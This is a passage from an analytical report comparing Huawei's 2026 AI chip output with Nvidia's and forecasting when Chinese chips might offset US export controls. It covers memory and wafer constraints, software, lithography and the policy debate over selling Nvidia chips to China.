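| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Each Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as about 0.8, so the total is

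(1,070,000 × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.8) ≈ 880,000 H100e.

The older chip scores higher because its logic dies are so much larger. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e, or 3.9 each. Huawei's average is 0.59. Nvidia therefore makes 3.9 times as many chips, each with about 6.6 times the arithmetic performance, and the two ratios multiply:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26.

Huawei's output is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's, using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. IFP estimates China's output at 1 to 2 percent of US production. IFP's figure is lower partly because US production also includes the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design.

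The least certain figure in the table is the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, because CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E in October. CXMT had also sent Huawei samples of the older HBM3, which should be fast enough for the 950DT. DeepSeek was using 950DTs to serve customers by 1 December, so some supply exists. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's, which would barely change the overall comparison.

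The 1.5 million total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expected shipments. It fits less well with Huawei's reported forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year. At early 2026 prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in about $12.5 billion, and the 950DTs would add roughly as much again at the September price. Huawei may have made the forecast before prices rose, may ship fewer chips, or may be keeping many for its own data centres.

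### Dies or memory?

Patel and colleagues made the strongest case that memory limits production. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on 7 nm and better processes at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910B, but Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips because it lacked the memory for more. They also noted that China had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

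In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. Their forecast for total output now looks too low, mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. They had thought such memory unsuitable for running the leading language models at scale, but half of Huawei's 2026 output uses it.

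Other analysts emphasise wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill, though their comparison does not include memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* lists both wafers and HBM as bottlenecks.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies. If 35 percent work, that leaves about 50, and the 1.07 million chips of this type in the 2026 estimate need

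1,070,000 × 2 ÷ 50 ≈ 43,000 wafers,

or about 3,600 a month. If SMIC also made all the dies for the 910Cs, which yield worse, and one package in five failed, Huawei would need around 11,000 wafers a month. That is a quarter of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues credit to SMIC. But Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's goal as a fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. On that figure Huawei would take more than half, and its phone chips and every other Chinese AI designer would have to share the rest.

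SMIC's published results don't show what limits Chinese AI chip production. Its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), but that figure includes older processes. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said most of the surge came from other parts for AI systems, such as power-management chips. Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, above the top of SMIC's forecast, because demand for AI-related parts, including power-management and controller chips, grew unexpectedly fast.

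Prices are a better guide to what limits production. The Standard reports that the people who told Reuters about the 2026 price rises linked them to the cost of HBM. Memory is almost certainly the limit for the 910C and the 950DT. It probably isn't for the 950PR if Epoch AI is right about the cheap memory, and wafers, yield or packaging may limit how many of those chips Huawei can make.

### The competition for parts

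SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, so Cambricon, the best-known Chinese rival to Huawei, depends on it as well. Some designers can still order from TSMC, but only simpler chips, with up to 30 billion transistors on a 16 nm process. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and that the rest goes to Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba, Baidu and others. It expects their share to grow.

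These companies are much smaller than Huawei in AI chips, but demand for their products is strong. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, and its revenue doubled in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan, about $890 million. It has raised the quoted price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent in two months. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips it had reserved for itself. Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX.

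Alibaba and Baidu design their own chips, which compete with Huawei's for the same parts. The chips Alibaba had supplied by the end of 2025 averaged only about 0.15 H100e each, and HBM used in weak chips can't go into Huawei's stronger ones.

Dividing the parts among many designers also makes large training runs harder. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, notes that chips from different makers use different software, network links and number formats, so a developer can't simply combine them for one large run. Developers can still spread experiments and inference across the mixed chips, which leaves the large groups of identical Huawei chips free for training.

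### Linking thousands of weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips, which on paper provide about 307 H100-equivalents of computing power, 1.7 times the 182 in Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwells. But it uses four times the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, so it does less than half as much arithmetic per watt. SemiAnalysis argues that this is a sensible tradeoff in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid contains.

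Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 chips. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that for thousands of chips. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data crossing the system passes through shared links that can get congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into this network but hasn't published the figures that would show how fast the data arrives at a distant chip.

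The design suits mixture-of-experts models. These models contain groups of parameters called experts, and spreading the experts over many chips gives the model more total memory. The messages between the chips are tiny, and Huawei says 96 percent of them are two bytes long. Unless the software keeps most of this traffic between neighbouring chips, the extra chips spend their time waiting.

Memory speed also narrows the gap with Nvidia. A 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second and Nvidia's B300 moves 8. When Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 and $40,000, the two chips tied at 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar, while Nvidia led by 3.4 to 1 on arithmetic per dollar. The September price rise undoes the tie. At $37,000, the 950DT gets

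4,000 ÷ 37,000 ≈ 0.11 gigabytes a second per dollar,

about half of Nvidia's figure. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300 for $40,000, though, so the Ascend may still be the best value available to them.

### Software

Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, which Nvidia and its customers have refined for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

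The best-known example is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek and Huawei have since worked on the software together. In September 2026 DeepSeek released a version of its matrix multiplication library that reached 99.8 percent of the 950DT's theoretical speed under some conditions (Mynavi News, *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ*, 2026). That result covers a single operation on one type of chip. A training run also has to move data among thousands of chips and recover when some of them fail, and the R2 attempt shows how hard that was on Ascend.

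Huawei also changed the hardware to help programmers. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 supports the execution model on which Nvidia built CUDA, though this support takes up some of the chip's area.

At least one Chinese company has trained a large model on domestic chips. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan didn't name the chip but said each had less than 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests it used the older 910B. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and could have finished in 33 days. Meituan reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version, but it hasn't disclosed how long the run took or what share of the chips' peak speed it used.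 LongCat scores well below the leading models, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### Ascend chips in service

Running a finished model is easier on Huawei's chips than training one. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, and measurements from that afternoon's peak traffic. It compared the chip with an unnamed competitor. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives both sets of figures.

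| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Industry observers generally take the competitor to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. This is a good guess because DeepSeek's software supports no older Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The Ascend earned 37 percent as much per hour. That falls between its arithmetic performance, which is 20 percent of a GB200's on the H100e scale, and its memory bandwidth, which is half of Blackwell's. The H100e count therefore understates what Huawei's chip can do at this kind of work by nearly half.

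The conditions favoured high throughput because, on average, 97.2 percent of each prompt was text that the system had already processed and stored, so the chips did not have to process most of it again. DeepSeek also left out what it pays for the chips and electricity. Without those costs, nobody can say which chip is cheaper to run, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

Cunningham's hardware model gives similar results for inference, with one of Nvidia's newer GB300s doing the work of about three 950DTs. For training large models, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten 950DTs, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in July that the company's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. That four-to-one ratio is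 reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training.

DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek will compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for supply.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Epoch counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. Its estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Those 910Cs equal about a sixth of all that Huawei made in 2025, yet the site has only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus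 2 in Tennessee.

The Horinger data centre gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of computing load, compared with about 1,210 for Nvidia's GB200. A Chinese data centre therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. China can supply that electricity. The substation serving Horinger can deliver 304 megawatts, and the three buildings in operation use about 170.

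## When could Chinese chips offset the controls?

Chinese chips could offset the controls in three senses, each on a different timeline. First, China could make as much AI compute each year as American companies do, which probably won't happen before the mid-2030s. Second, it could give one or two developers enough chips to compete at the frontier. A single large training run on Chinese chips might be possible in 2027, but matching all of a frontier developer's other computing would take until 2030 or later. Third, China could make enough chips to serve its own users. Several banks expect this around 2028, while Goldman Sachs doesn't expect it even by 2035.

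### Matching American output

Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's chip output from the supply of HBM, the part Huawei lacks most. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, will devote to HBM: 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the forecast, Huawei's share of that memory falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as rivals take more. Huawei also gets all of XMC's HBM output, which is a tenth of CXMT's. Finished chips follow wafer starts by five months, so the 2028 chips use memory from wafers that CXMT starts between August 2027 and July 2028, before it reaches 100,000 a month.

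On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of the nearly 100 million that Nvidia would make. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

The forecast implies that output of chips with Chinese HBM will grow about eightfold in two years, from 120,000 H100e in 2026 (240,000 chips at 0.5 H100e each). Its total is close to the roughly 880,000 H100e that Huawei will already make in 2026, but most of those chips use slower memory, which the forecast leaves out, or stockpiled foreign HBM, which is running out.

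The forecast of 1 million H100e doesn't cover everything China will make. Other designers get 35 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2028, and if they used it as well as Huawei does, they would add about 0.47 million H100e. If Huawei also kept making 750,000 chips a year with slower memory, it would add another 0.375 million. The total would be

1.0 + 0.47 + 0.375 ≈ 1.8 million H100e,

or about 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Logic dies or packaging could also run short before memory does, in which case even 1 million is too high.

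Epoch AI also considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then be equivalent to about 11 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, over three times the revenue Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI calls the quantity implausible.

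For 2030, Epoch AI has only a rough calculation with optimistic inputs. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese memory makers will together process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei hasn't published specifications for the Ascend 980, the chip it will be selling then, so Epoch AI assumes it is eight times as fast as the Ascend 950, or about 4 H100e. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make 3 million to 4.5 million chips, equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100e. Some analysts expect China to process only 1.4 million memory wafers a month by then, which would reduce the result to between 8 million and 13 million H100e.

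### From a memory shortage to a performance gap

China's memory output grows fast in this forecast, but Huawei gains little on Nvidia because Nvidia's chips do more and more computing with each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI separates Nvidia's advantage in memory supply from its advantage in computing per gigabyte. The table compares Nvidia's output with that of Ascend chips that use Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
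|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Arithmetic performance per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total arithmetic performance | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71-fold | 32-fold |

In 2026 Nvidia's lead comes almost entirely from having more memory. By 2028 its advantage in computing power per gigabyte is nearly as large as its advantage in memory supply, partly because HBM is scarce for Nvidia too. Nvidia first planned to give its Rubin Ultra chip 1 terabyte of memory but is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. With the original terabyte, the advantage per gigabyte would be roughly a quarter as large.

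Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more logic dies for each gigabyte of memory, and SMIC might not have enough wafers to make them.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process fits only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei therefore needs bigger dies, or more dies in each package, to supply most of the gain:

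4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as much silicon,

unless better design does some of the work. Bigger dies and fuller packages would also lower yields. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That leaves Huawei about four years behind.

Huawei's 2028 chips would supply 3.2 percent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's, about three times the percentage for arithmetic performance.

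### The relative gap and the absolute gap

The ratio between American and Chinese output can shrink while the difference between them grows. If China relies only on Chinese HBM, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Chinese output falls from about 200 to 1 in 2026 to about 100 to 1 in 2028, while the difference rises from about 23 million H100e a year to about 99 million.

In the optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 alone, two to three times the 6.1 million that the five largest American developers together used at the end of 2025. But that is only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled just once more by 2030, Huawei's would be 6 to 9 percent of it. Counting chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD would lower that share further.

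The absolute amount of computing power China has matters for tasks that need a fixed quantity, such as running a model as capable as today's for every office worker in China or using one to search for software flaws. The ratio of Chinese to American computing power matters more in a race to build the best model, because American developers will also have more chips each year.

### Lithography machines and stacked chips

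A Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine would do the most to close the gap, because SMIC could print denser chips without the repeated passes it needs now. *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Daily Sabah, December 2025), a Reuters investigation, reported that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The main obstacle was getting optical systems as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

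ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. China should need less time, because it has engineers who worked on ASML's machines, it can take parts from old machines, and it knows the technology works. If it needed half as long, its machines would be ready for commercial production in about 2034.

The light source is another obstacle. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype in October 2026 that it says produces more than 15 watts of EUV light, and it expects to commercialise the technology in three to five years. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that Langdao seems to measure the light where it is produced, while ASML measures it further along, after some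 has been lost. ASML's early machines had sources of 10 or 11 watts between 2007 and 2012, seven to twelve years before commercial production. At the same pace, a Chinese machine with Langdao's source would reach commercial production between 2033 and 2038. The Shenzhen project may have a stronger source, but nobody has published its power.

The specialists quoted in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless.

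China has made more progress with immersion deep ultraviolet machines, the older type that SMIC uses. A state-owned company, Aishengna, planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The Chinese machines are still far from matching ASML's, and for now they would mainly be useful as a fallback if the United States persuaded the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines in China.

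Huawei plans to get around its lack of EUV lithography with LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two stacked dies and joins them by bonding their copper pads directly together. This can fit up to twice as many transistors in the same footprint and replaces some long wires across the chip with short vertical connections. Huawei has started with its 2026 phone chip, for which it reports 54 percent more transistors in the same area. It also reports either 41 percent less power use or a 13 percent higher clock speed, depending on the setting.

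The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Stacking is much harder for an AI chip than for a phone chip, because AI chips are larger and hotter. Epoch AI compares a phone die with a 70 percent chance of working and an 800 square millimetre AI die with a 12 percent chance. Both dies in a stack have to work, so the chances are

0.70² = 49 percent for the phone chip and 0.12² ≈ 1.4 percent for the AI chip,

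even before any failure in the bonding itself. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. It can still import most of the bonding machines, because US controls don't cover them. The controls do affect some tools Huawei will need to improve yields and to stack three or more layers, which it will probably need to reach its 2031 goal of matching the density of a 1.4 nm process.

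LogicFolding probably won't close the gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia is expected to stack logic too. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly use two layers of a 1.6 nm-class process. That would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for an Ascend chip on SMIC's next process.

Model designs that need less memory bandwidth could help China sooner, because Huawei could build more chips like the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more such chips, though they could change. The same designs would ease Nvidia's memory shortage, so they might raise Chinese output without raising it relative to Nvidia's.

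### Serving Chinese users

Bank forecasts sound much more favourable to China, mainly because they measure different things. JPMorgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80 percent of China's demand for AI infrastructure by 2028, up from about 40 percent in 2025, according to UDN's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估2028年陸產AI晶片自供率達8成*. UBS expects them to take 83 percent of the Chinese market in 2027 and 88 percent in 2028, according to HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍*. The research firm TrendForce expects nearly 90 percent as early as 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

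Chinese companies' share of AI chip sales in China can rise simply because foreign chips disappear. Chinese buyers got about 4 million AI chips in 2025, including 2.4 million from Nvidia and AMD. If Nvidia and AMD sold nothing and Chinese companies sold no more than before, the Chinese share would be 100 percent, but buyers would have only about 1.6 million chips.

Counting chips makes China's position look stronger than counting compute. JPMorgan expects Chinese companies to supply 2 million AI chips in 2026, 3 million in 2027 and 5 million in 2028. It also expects 26.4 million AI chips to ship worldwide in 2027, according to TMTPost's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. If that total includes the Chinese chips, they are 11 percent of it. But if the Chinese chips average 0.5 H100e and the others average 2.3, like Google's TPUv7, the Chinese share of compute is

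(3 × 0.5) ÷ (3 × 0.5 + 23.4 × 2.3) ≈ 2.7 percent.

The research firm Bernstein expects China's supply of AI chips to overtake its demand by 2028, Wccftech reports. Aigazine puts supply at $91 billion and demand at $88 billion. How much compute $91 billion represents depends on chip prices. At the September 2026 price of about $37,000 for an Ascend 950DT, it would buy about 2.5 million chips, or 1.2 million H100e. At $20,000, the price Epoch AI had assumed before the increase, it would buy 2.3 million H100e. Newer chips will probably give more compute for the money by 2028, but higher prices alone could make the market look better supplied.

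Morgan Stanley's forecasts depend on wafers and yield. An earlier one, described by Index.vn, put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 76 percent by 2030. It assumed that China's output of advanced logic wafers would rise to 20,000 a month by 2027 and 50,000 by 2030, and that about half the dies would work. A wafer holds about 140 dies for an Ascend 950, and each chip needs two, so that would be enough for

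50,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 21 million chips a year.

Phone chips and other products would use many of the wafers, but China would still have far more logic than it needs for its own AI chips. Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but expected about 300,000 if it had only Chinese HBM. A forecast based only on wafers can therefore be more than ten times higher than one that also counts memory. Morgan Stanley has since lowered its estimate for the end of the decade to 70 percent, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

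Goldman Sachs has a longer forecast, in which the growth of demand matters most. It expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow 46 percent a year to 2035. The shortfall would narrow from 92 percent of demand to 34 percent, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). It assumes that demand grows 17 percent a year, as Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports. China met 8 percent of its demand in 2025, so by 2035 it would meet

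0.08 × (1.46 ÷ 1.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73,

or 73 percent, which agrees with Goldman's figure once rounding is allowed for. If demand grew 30 percent a year instead, China would meet only about a quarter of it in 2035. These wafers also go into phones and other products, so the forecast isn't only about AI.

China's official plans suggest fairly slow growth in compute. The government aims for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 9.9 million H100e. HK01 puts current capacity at 2,592 exaflops, so reaching the target would take growth of about 40 percent a year, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If China needs only that much compute, it can become self-sufficient much sooner, but it would then fall further behind the United States in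 compute.

Chinese chips are already good enough for much of the work of serving users. Deutsche Bank estimates that DeepSeek earns a gross margin of about 80 percent when it runs V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank warns that DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for chips than its competitors do. Supply is the larger problem for now. JPMorgan puts the shortage of several kinds of AI hardware at 25 to 30 percent, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华尔街金融机构：美国技术限制或加速中国半导体自主化进程*.

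Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of chips abroad, which they could now lose under the November rule. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace them, although buyers also need Huawei's chips for growth. By 2028, Chinese chips could therefore probably keep today's services running, but whether they can also meet new demand depends on how fast it grows.

### Equipping one or two developers

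China could compete at the frontier with far less compute than the United States if it gave most of its best chips to one or two companies. DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia would have at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100e. At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six to fourteen weeks. If an Ascend does roughly half the training work its rating implies, as Cunningham estimates, the run would take about twelve to twenty-eight weeks. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

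In theory, a Chinese developer could train a frontier-scale model on Chinese chips in 2027, if the campus opens in time. But that run would be about ten times larger than the largest known run on Chinese chips, which trained Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

A frontier developer needs chips for much more than final training runs. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so DeepSeek's campus would have about 7 percent as much. If Huawei kept making 880,000 H100e a year until the end of 2028 and sold every chip to a single developer, that developer would have

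3 × 880,000 ≈ 2.6 million H100e,

about half of what OpenAI should have at the end of 2026. A company that received all of Huawei's output would still be at least two years behind.

Even the optimistic case for 2030 leaves a lag of about three years. OpenAI expects to have data centre capacity in the low double-digit gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts and got 1,210 H100e per megawatt, as with Nvidia's GB200, it would have about 14.5 million H100e. Huawei would make about that many in all of 2030.

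Pooling would also leave ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else in China with fewer chips to serve their users. A co-head of JPMorgan's Asian technology research, quoted in Now Finance's *摩通料AI基礎設施投資周期再持續至少12個月*, expects the Chinese cloud market to consolidate because only a few companies can afford the investment. That could concentrate chips without a government order, but it would favour the large platforms over start-ups such as DeepSeek.

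The same analyst says that most leading Chinese models are still trained on Nvidia chips and that DeepSeek is the most aggressive in using Chinese ones. The analyst expects more local computing power in three to five years. Deutsche Bank also thinks large-scale pre-training still depends on advanced computing power abroad.

Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at performance close to that of leading Western developers. He thinks this depends on how much use developers can still get from the Nvidia chips they have, and on whether systems built on Huawei's chips can run reliably for long periods. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, which would be a direct test. A strong V5 would show that one well-supplied company can train a large model on Chinese chips, though most other developers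 would still be short of those chips. Kyle Chan expects the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones to widen in the near term, even though switching to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

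## Does withholding chips speed up China's chip industry?

Withholding chips has probably given Huawei and its Chinese competitors more customers and better software. It hasn't yet given them many more chips to sell, because they are short of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, which US controls also limit. Letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China in 2026 changed little, because the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

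### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans on chip sales strengthen the Chinese chipmakers Washington wants to hold back. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese designer. That designer doesn't have to compete with Nvidia, spends the revenue on better chips, and learns from customers who use its chips for real work. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," Huang told investors in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He put China's AI market at $50 billion.

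On this view, sales keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

The Trump administration gave a similar but vaguer reason when it opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, as saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the rule itself, BIS cites the national security benefits of US leadership in AI and doesn't mention Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued more explicitly that exporting such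 chips discourages Chinese competitors, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Nvidia and the US government, which takes 25 percent, both make money from the sales.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that US chip controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term. He would still keep controls on the most advanced chips, but put most of the government's effort into other parts of AI policy.

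### The argument for withholding

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, answered Huang's argument before the same Senate committee in June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) says that Beijing's drive for self-reliance began long before the chip controls and would continue without them. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail, none of which faced comparable US controls, but it is struggling in AI chips because controls deny it time, tools and know-how. Feith concludes that relaxing the controls would "subsidize" Chinese self-sufficiency.

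The history supports Feith on the goal, since China wanted its own chip industry anyway, but not on the pace, since the controls made the project urgent. Chan writes that China's two largest foundries date from the 1990s and 2000, and that its plan to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030 dates from 2014. But he also says that US actions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". These began with the measures that cut Huawei off from TSMC and kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, followed by the October 2022 and 2023 controls.

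Feith compares chips with solar panels and batteries, industries in which China caught up while it was free to buy foreign machines and expertise. That history is a good reason to withhold chipmaking machines, but it is weak evidence on whether withholding finished chips helps Huawei.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also opposes sales. He wrote in January that they would boost China's domestic chip industry, the opposite of what Huang predicts. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs more chips than it can get. In Congress, members of both parties oppose sales. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth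 Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to withhold both the chips and the machines that make them.

### What Beijing did when sales were legal

If American controls are what protect Huawei's market, lifting them should have opened it. Beijing instead put up barriers of its own:

- **August 2025.** Weeks after Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 again, Beijing in effect blocked them, Asia Financial reports.
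- **January 2026.** Officials told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary and told customs agents not to let the chips in. They had also considered making H200 buyers purchase a set proportion of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).
- **July 2026.** Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. They would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, as Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports. The total might stay below 200,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
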